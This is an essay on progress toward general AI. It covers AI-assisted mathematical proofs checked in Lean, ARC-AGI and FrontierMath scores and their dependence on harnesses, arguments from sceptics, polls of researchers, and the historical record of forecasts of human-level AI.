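No outside body has vouched for the whole collection. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on how to release it, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the group did not endorse the findings. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the families for new mathematical ideas but did not compile any of the Lean code.

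### The Riemann hypothesis

Outsiders checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much more thoroughly. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. The function is closely tied to where the prime numbers fall.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, after working on it with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, he steered the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. In a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

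The next day the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which gives four grounds:

1. **The statement is the right one.** It comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll had reported on a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof.
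2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with a separate file containing Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's own kernel and programs by other people in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

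None of the four grounds depends on trusting Alpöge, his employer or Claude, though outsiders had some reason to be wary because Anthropic went public that week.

The joint statement covers only the original hypothesis. Alpöge's files also prove a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, and Sutherland's detailed published log includes checks of that version. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that by 22 November all 175,187 files had compiled and the five main theorems matched their intended statements, but Sutherland was still rerunning the full proof through Lean's kernel. According to Inc. Russia, he had finished by 27 November and all the main tests had succeeded.

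The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not yet recognised the problem as solved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", as IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

General acceptance may take a while, because the proof is an extreme example of something anyone can inspect but nobody understands. Each step follows from earlier ones by known rules, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the whole, and Alpöge admits that he doesn't either. Klainerman gives an older example of the gap between proving and understanding. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations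 of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later explained why, using the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and mathematicians still use his theory. Techno-Science reports that researchers are now trying to turn the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis into an explanation short enough for specialists to follow.

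## Are today's learning methods enough for general AI?

No expert system did anything comparable to proving the Riemann hypothesis. But MYCIN and XCON also did more than most people had expected of a computer, and their success led Feigenbaum and Lenat to a conclusion about general AI that turned out to be wrong. Some sceptics think people are now making the same mistake about learned systems. Their argument runs roughly like this:

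1. Expert systems matched specialists at some hard jobs.
2. Well-informed people took this as a sign that more of the same would lead to general AI.
3. It didn't, because of problems that the early successes had not revealed.
4. Learned systems now match specialists at some hard jobs, and well-informed people again expect more of the same to lead to general AI.
5. So learned systems may stall too.

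It is hard to disagree with a conclusion qualified by "may". AI has disappointed people before. AAAI (2025), the main scientific society for AI research, attributes several past "winters", when AI lost support, to over-promising. How much more we can learn from this history depends on whether the problems that stopped expert systems also affect learned ones.

### Which of the old causes still apply?

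Entering knowledge by hand was probably the biggest obstacle, and pretraining on text has mostly removed it. Narrowness has mostly gone too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays a history professor's report that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, identified who made an anonymous sketchbook of 1808 in 22 minutes and also found a new archival source. These successes were selected, but MYCIN had no similar range of successes to select from.

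The typical expert system did not learn at all. Today's models learn during training, but after release their weights usually stay fixed until the developer issues a new version. If a user corrects a mistake, the model may repeat it the next day unless the software around it has saved a note.

Learned systems also resemble expert systems in where they succeed. Written rules lasted in jobs where people had already settled what counts as correct, and learned systems have made their most impressive progress in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Software can't check a hiring decision or a legal settlement. Success in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to the rest of intellectual work, as XCON's success with computer orders was. This seems to me a better reason for doubt than the fact that expert systems stalled, and it makes tests on unfamiliar tasks especially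 interesting.

### What the ARC tests ask for

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that are fairly easy for people but hard for AI systems. Its co-founder, the AI researcher François Chollet, thinks of intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so he is not very impressed by a system that has only accumulated many skills.

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An invented example is "colour each shape according to the number of holes in it". Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old puzzles doesn't help much. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder of the two, and the best general models scored about 3% on it in May 2025. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring above 90%, as the commentator Alberto noted in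 *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level a system completes, it gets

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

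up to a maximum of 1. If a person needs 20 actions and the AI needs 40, the AI gets 25%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only moves that change the game count as actions.

At launch, the highest-scoring leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 0.37%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

Comparing such scores with a human score of 100%, as people often do, is misleading. People solved all the games, but that doesn't mean each person solved every game as efficiently as the standard requires. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes a figure well below 100% quite plausible.

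### Why GPT-6 Astra got both 62.7% and 99.9%

On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, on a private set of games. The two scores are for different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can see of its earlier play.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two set-ups. The Standard harness works in the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which programmers call compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

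| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already seen how much the harness matters in July, when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score. The harness ARC Prize was then using discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning kept and compaction switched on, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced about a sixth as much text.

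In the Provider Adapter column, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Astra does better there with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with the maximum. So in the Standard harness, Astra was probably limited more by memory than by its ability to work out the games.

Whether this is cheating depends on what the software contains. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had hand-crafted a harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That harness was much like an expert system, including in its brittleness. OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, contain no strategy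 for any particular game.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an eightfold rise in about two months. For the question of general AI, I would put more weight on the 99.9% than ARC Prize does. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. But people will use a model together with its software, and a person who forgot their reasoning after every move would do badly too.

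On 96% of levels, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. This is an easier comparison than the one The Decoder described at launch, when the standard was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. People are still cheaper, however. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted.

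ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI. Unlike an office job, the games are small, each has a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result.

### FrontierMath and open problems

FrontierMath, a set of original problems collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, tests depth in a single field. Each problem has a definite answer, often a very large number, that a program can check and nobody is likely to guess. Problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, can take a specialist weeks. When Epoch released the tier in July 2025, the best models could solve only a few of its problems. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives Astra's score as 98%.

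OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason for some caution. The format also has a weakness, since a model can sometimes get the right number by spotting a pattern in easy cases, without being able to prove it.

Open problems have no answer to look up, so they are better evidence, and the results have kept coming since September. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several from November besides the Riemann hypothesis:

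- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs, both checked in Lean, of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two classes of algebraic calculation, VP and VNP, and is a relative of the famous P versus NP problem. Anthropic's paper admits that only AI readers had judged whether its Lean statements match the mathematical claim.
- Nathaniel Craig, a physicist and visiting scientist at OpenAI, worked with Astra on putting the Standard Model of particle physics onto a grid of points. He supplied a strategy and Astra did most of the detailed proof. He calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".
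- Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, used Astra to write an 83-page proposal for a quantum theory of gravity. Physicists are disputing it, and nobody has verified it.

Confidence in the results falls as checking gets harder. Lean can check the VP and VNP proofs against their formal statements, but no program can confirm that a theory of gravity describes the world.

Less famous problems may be a better guide to ordinary research. For *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a short description of a topic, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, acting on the results of each step. The researchers supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal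 proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. So far, the experiment shows that agents can produce plausible research in bulk, but not how much of it is right, new or useful.

### Computing power and small improvements

People who think current methods are enough also have a simple argument about the next few years. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate the growth of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms make the same hardware go about 3 times as far:

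1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 to be cautious. Three more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by 1,000.

According to Genewein and colleagues, most of the factor of 3 comes from many small changes that add up, and much less comes from rare inventions like the transformer. If that continues, researchers may not need a breakthrough to build general AI.

The argument is weakest on how much ability the extra computing adds, which Genewein and colleagues don't think anyone can settle in advance. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much computing, ability rises by only one step a year. Spending also can't keep growing like this for long. Another decade at 2.5 times a year would multiply it by more than 9,000, far more than the world economy could pay for. If spending stopped growing, the other two factors would still give growth of 4.5 times a year.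 Genewein and colleagues allow that progress with current methods may reach its limits by the end of the decade.

Good training text is also running short (see the section on learning). Genewein and colleagues suggest that models could instead train on data they generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. AlphaGo did something similar by playing against itself, but Go has a clear winner. It is less obvious how a model would practise a task such as giving good advice to a grieving family, where success is harder to judge.

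### Memory, reliability and physical skill

Fixed weights are a serious limitation for many jobs. After six months, an employee knows which client always pays late and which colleague to ask about the database, mostly without writing it down. A language model has to get this kind of knowledge from its context, the text it can take in at one time.

OpenAI's version of the ARC-AGI-3 harness allowed 175,000 tokens of context, or about 130,000 words at three quarters of a word per token. A person who hears 20,000 words a day hears that many in less than a week. Some models can take in much more. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reads about 1,500 pages at once, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Summaries and saved notes extend the context further, and Astra scored 99.9% using them, so they can work very well within a game. I don't know of comparable evidence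 that they work over a year in a job, where nobody can tell in advance which details will matter.

Reliability is a separate problem. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without a mistake 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%. Real agents can do better than this because they may notice and correct their mistakes, especially when they can run a test. They are also improving. OpenAI's mid-priced model GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, had an error rate of 16.7% on one of the company's internal benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for the model it replaced. A firm could not leave work unsupervised at a 16.7% error rate, though the benchmark may well be harder than the firm's own work.

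Checking AI output also takes time. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Most of them evidently still save time overall, but only because they know enough to check it.

Physical skill lags well behind. In a sixth area, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents could only propose laboratory experiments, which nobody has yet carried out. Robots have much less to learn from because there is no equivalent of the internet for touch, such as how a loose screw feels. This matters if general AI is defined as covering every occupation, including jobs such as plumbing, but the definition used here covers only intellectual work.

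### What the sceptics argue, and what has changed

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company trying a different approach. He argues that text describes too little of the world. In his view, a machine needs a "world model", an internal simulation of what would happen if it took a given action, which it would learn largely from video and other sensory data.

One of LeCun's examples turned out to be wrong. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text contains this. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Astra's play is also some evidence against his general argument, because ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact models of their rules and used these to plan. But a small game on a grid is much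 simpler than a kitchen, so LeCun's doubts about physical skill remain reasonable.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wrote with Lenat about trust in language models, argues that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. He wants to combine them with explicit rules and symbols. The title of his March 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was wrong as a forecast of the technology's abilities, but his criticism of its reliability has proved more accurate. The Lean proofs also partly support his case for combining the two approaches, though Gemini Deep Think did well at the Olympiad without Lean.

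Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, is less opposed to current methods. In an October 2025 interview, he said agents still lacked several things an employee has, including continual learning, so you can't tell them something and expect them to remember it. He also said coding agents had been little help with an unusual program he was writing, but by January 2026 he reported that agents were doing most of his coding. His point about continual learning still holds, except that agents can retain some information through notes and summaries.

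TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reports that Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who contributed to the AAAI report, criticised the huge investment in scaling because nothing comparable had gone into understanding how the systems work. His criticism is about priorities and safety as much as it is a prediction about whether scaling will work, since engineers have often built things that worked before anyone understood them.

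The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the abilities that the AAAI panel found lacking in March 2025: long-term planning, continual learning, memory for particular events, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Astra had to work out causes and effects to win its games, and the agents in the Riemann work sustained a very long argument. Those results weaken the panel's claims about causal reasoning and planning, at least for tasks with a clear goal. There is much less evidence against its claims about continual learning, memory and real-world interaction. Gusev and Bernal Neira warn that a limitation found in one model is evidence about that model on that date, which is fair given the record of older claims. But it doesn't follow that the same methods will overcome every remaining limitation.

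### Two polls of researchers

The most quoted figure on this question comes from AAAI's survey for the same report, in which 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Of the 475 respondents, about a fifth were students, two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research.

The 76% probably covers only some of the 475 respondents, because they chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, and AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports 36% for its own theme. If general AI drew similar numbers, the 76% is a share of about 170 to 260 people. They answered before most of the results described above.

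In TechSpot's paraphrase, the question is about more computing power and data for current models. Someone could doubt that this is enough and still expect general AI to come from a series of modest improvements in training, such as the reinforcement learning that produced the reasoning models.

A newer poll by Cybernews, an online news outlet, found opinion more evenly divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including papers without peer review, answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Of these, 52.4% said that general AI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said that current methods are enough and 26.2% said that they might be. For superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, the share who wanted a breakthrough rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA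 menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

The 52.4% amounts to 54 people. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the poll can't show whether a majority of researchers hold this view. The two polls also had different respondents and different questions, so the fall from 76% doesn't show that researchers have changed their minds.

Cybernews also asked when general AI would arrive, and 66% of respondents said it already exists or will within five years. Since 52.4% said it needs a breakthrough, at least 18% must have given both answers. They presumably expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened.

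## How have forecasts of human-level AI shifted, and how accurate were they?

People have been predicting dates for general AI since 1950, long before the Cybernews poll in which some researchers said they expect it soon. Enough of those dates have passed that we can judge how reliable such predictions are. Early forecasters usually wrote about machines with human-level intelligence, or machines that could do any work a person can, and seldom defined either.

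### Turing, Simon and Minsky

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In his imitation game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years an average judge would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" after five minutes. He thought the machine would need a memory of about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes. A good home computer had close to that in 2000, but no program of that time could play the game nearly well enough. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute games in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had been told what sort of person to imitate. On that evidence Turing's date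 was about 25 years too early. In a 1952 radio discussion he was more cautious about a harder test, saying it would take at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first programs to prove theorems in logic, was much bolder. In 1957 he predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took forty years to come true. When the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important. In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but the prediction was not indisputably fulfilled until the results of 2026.

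In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Twenty years later, they could still do only narrow tasks, such as XCON's checking of computer orders. Marvin Minsky, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines "within a generation". That clearly had not happened by the mid-1990s, about a generation later.

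The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, but Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

### Lighthill's report and Michie's poll

The reaction came in 1973, when the British government's Science Research Council published a report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill. He concluded that in no part of the field had discoveries "produced the major impact that was then promised". He blamed much of this on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. Britain cut its funding for AI research. Lighthill gave no date for human-level AI, so his view can't be scored the way Simon's forecast can. In a televised debate he called the general-purpose robot a mirage,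 and more than fifty years later no robot can do all the ordinary work of a household.

One of his opponents in that debate was Donald Michie of Edinburgh, who had just published a less famous set of forecasts. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, who estimated how long it would take for a computing system to show adult human-level intelligence. *Michie Survey*, from AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts about AI, describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The 20-year forecasts, for 1992, were wrong. The 50-year forecasts, for 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, were too early by most definitions, but not absurdly so.

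Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, describe the poll's respondents as people who attended a lecture series at University College London. They probably confused the lecture audience with the respondents, because Michie's own paper mentions those lectures only as the basis of his article.

Michie's poll suggests that not everyone in early AI was wildly optimistic. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* pointed out in 2015 that almost three quarters of the answers had not yet been proved wrong. The field's early reputation for optimism rests on a few famous statements. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* includes only six public predictions from before 1980, and all six put human-level AI less than 30 years away, 30 years being the median for the whole collection. If early predictors had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all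 six falling below the median would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Those six people therefore seem to have been unusually hopeful, but Michie's poll covered about ten times as many.

People who make public predictions are also a biased sample, because someone with an exciting date has more reason to announce it. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey medians were roughly a decade later.

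Michie declined to give a date for human-level AI. He thought that a primitive "working model", able to plan, perceive, recover from mistakes and learn from experience, was "not very far off", but he treated the time from there to near-human performance as a separate question. He said there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

### Moravec and Kurzweil count operations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to give forecasts an objective basis. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching the brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

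The hardware came early, but the machines were not intelligent. Virginia Tech built one of that speed for about $5 million in 2003, and Sony's PlayStation 5 reached it in 2020 for $500, though with less precise arithmetic. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call predicting AI from hardware progress "Moore's law hence AI", after the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They accept the argument only if the predictor also shows that no new ideas are needed, and they found that predictors often left that step out.

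Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, reasoned in a similar way and has a better record than most. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by about 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. Since 1999 he has said that a computer will pass the Turing test, as people now call Turing's game, by 2029. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on this prediction. The bet's rules give each judge two hours with each contestant, so the five-minute games of 2025 don't settle it.

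Kurzweil's date looked early for a long time. According to AI Impacts (2015), most surveys up to then had medians between 2040 and 2050, and the median date in public statements was 2042.

### Pessimists were wrong too

Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who argued that experts don't follow rules, wrote in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he lost to MacHack, a chess program written at MIT. Dreyfus replied that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, which is fair, but chess was a poor example of what computers can't do.

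In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The astrophysicist Piet Hut then told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, nineteen years later.

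In 1973 Michie called language the "graveyard" of machine translation projects and thought only a knowledge-based system could translate well. As an example, he used a pair of sentences by Terry Winograd. In both, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration, in one because "they" feared violence and in the other because "they" advocated revolution. Working out who "they" are takes some knowledge of politics. Michie was right that good translation needs such knowledge, but wrong if he meant that somebody would have to write it down.

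A more recent example concerns AI's own ability to forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) revisits his claim from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thinks it was probably true when he wrote it. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in the view that AI can now compete, but the tournament result doesn't depend on him. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who simply extended the trend lines got this right, having long expected it in 2026 or 2027.

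On the whole, optimists were wrong about general intelligence and pessimists were wrong about particular tasks. Hofstadter's guess, for example, was too pessimistic because he assumed that a task that requires general intelligence in a person must also require it in a machine.

### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

An old joke in the field is that human-level AI is twenty years away and always will be. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of any range, and calculated how many years after the prediction it fell.

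They reported that 21 of 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of 33 others fell 16 to 25 years ahead, or 36% of the total. This was the most common range, but nearly two thirds of predictions fell outside it, so it is a considerable exaggeration to say that AI is "always" about 20 years away. They also tested another joke, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death.

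The paper's most quoted conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. The analysis had used a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. An AI researcher who gave reasons therefore counted as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the Life article, counted as an expert. Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the error, attributed it to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published the spreadsheet.

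Armstrong then redid the count with people sorted by occupation, using a somewhat wider window.

| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but people who had chosen to work on general AI were more hopeful about it than other AI researchers. This could reflect either better information or wishful thinking.

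A second argument in the paper also fails. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 predictions already proved wrong were spread over the future much like the whole collection, and inferred that newer predictions probably shared their faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person each predicts AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed:

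- all three of the 10-year predictions,
- the 20-year predictions from 1980 and 1990,
- the 30-year prediction from 1980.

Ten-year predictions make up half of the failed predictions but only a third of the whole collection. Short predictions fail first, so the failed ones should tend to be shorter than the collection as a whole, even if people's forecasting habits never change. If both groups have similar time spans, later predictors probably behaved differently from earlier ones.

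Predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. This can suggest that forecasters learned nothing from the passing years, but a constant distance can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, whatever has happened before, will always put the 50% point about twenty years away, since 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. They think it depends on a discovery that could come at any time, so another year without it gives them almost no reason to change their estimate.

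### How dates have moved since 2020

The best-known forecasts now put human-level AI fewer years away than they once did. Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, has two long-running questions on the subject. The harder one is about the date of the "first general AI system". In 2020 the median forecast was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031. It became later during 2025, at about 2033, and in July 2026 it was October 2032.

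The median forecast for the easier question, about "weakly general AI", moved from about 2042 to about 2028 in the first half of 2022, after a run of impressive new models, and to about 2026 the following year. In July 2026 weakly general AI had still not arrived, and the median was August 2028.

These dates moved later even though most AI abilities were arriving earlier than forecast. Part of the reason may be the questions' detailed criteria. To count as weakly general, a single system has to learn an old video game from limited play and pass a version of the Turing test from a contest that no longer takes place, so forecasters must also guess whether anyone will run the tests. The harder question requires a robot to assemble a model car, so its median date is probably too late for general AI defined by intellectual work alone.

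Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, have also revised their dates in both directions. Their revisions concern several milestones, which news stories often confuse:

- **AGI.** In 2018 Kokotajlo's median was 2070. When the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, in April 2025, it was about 2028, and by the end of that year about 2030.
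- **An automated coder**, meaning an AI that could do all the programming at a leading AI company. At the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these to about mid-2028 and mid-2030.
- **Superintelligence.** Press reports in January 2026 gave 2034 as the group's new date, and several presented the change as a delay to the whole scenario.

The seven-year gap between the "2027" of the title and 2034 doesn't measure the delay, because the two figures aren't comparable. Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the scenario described the authors' most likely course of events, not their median forecast. The most likely single year can come well before the median when a forecaster also allows for long delays. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and spreads the other 80% thinly over the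 following decades, 2027 is still the most likely year, but their median may be in the 2030s.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Forecasts of smaller milestones are easier to score than dates for general AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts in relevant fields. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, explains that its four stages gave participants an incentive to persuade each other as well as to be accurate.

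On one question, the median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute checked the forecasts that year and found that superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several exam-style benchmarks, and the experts were again closer. Across all the subjects of the tournament, though, neither group was clearly more accurate.

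Newer forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction. The first three rows of this table come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, and the rest from Todd.

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises), 2025 | Median survey respondent | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), 2025 | Median survey respondent | 60% | 72.6% |
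| FrontierMath, 2025 | Median survey respondent | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming), end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
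| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
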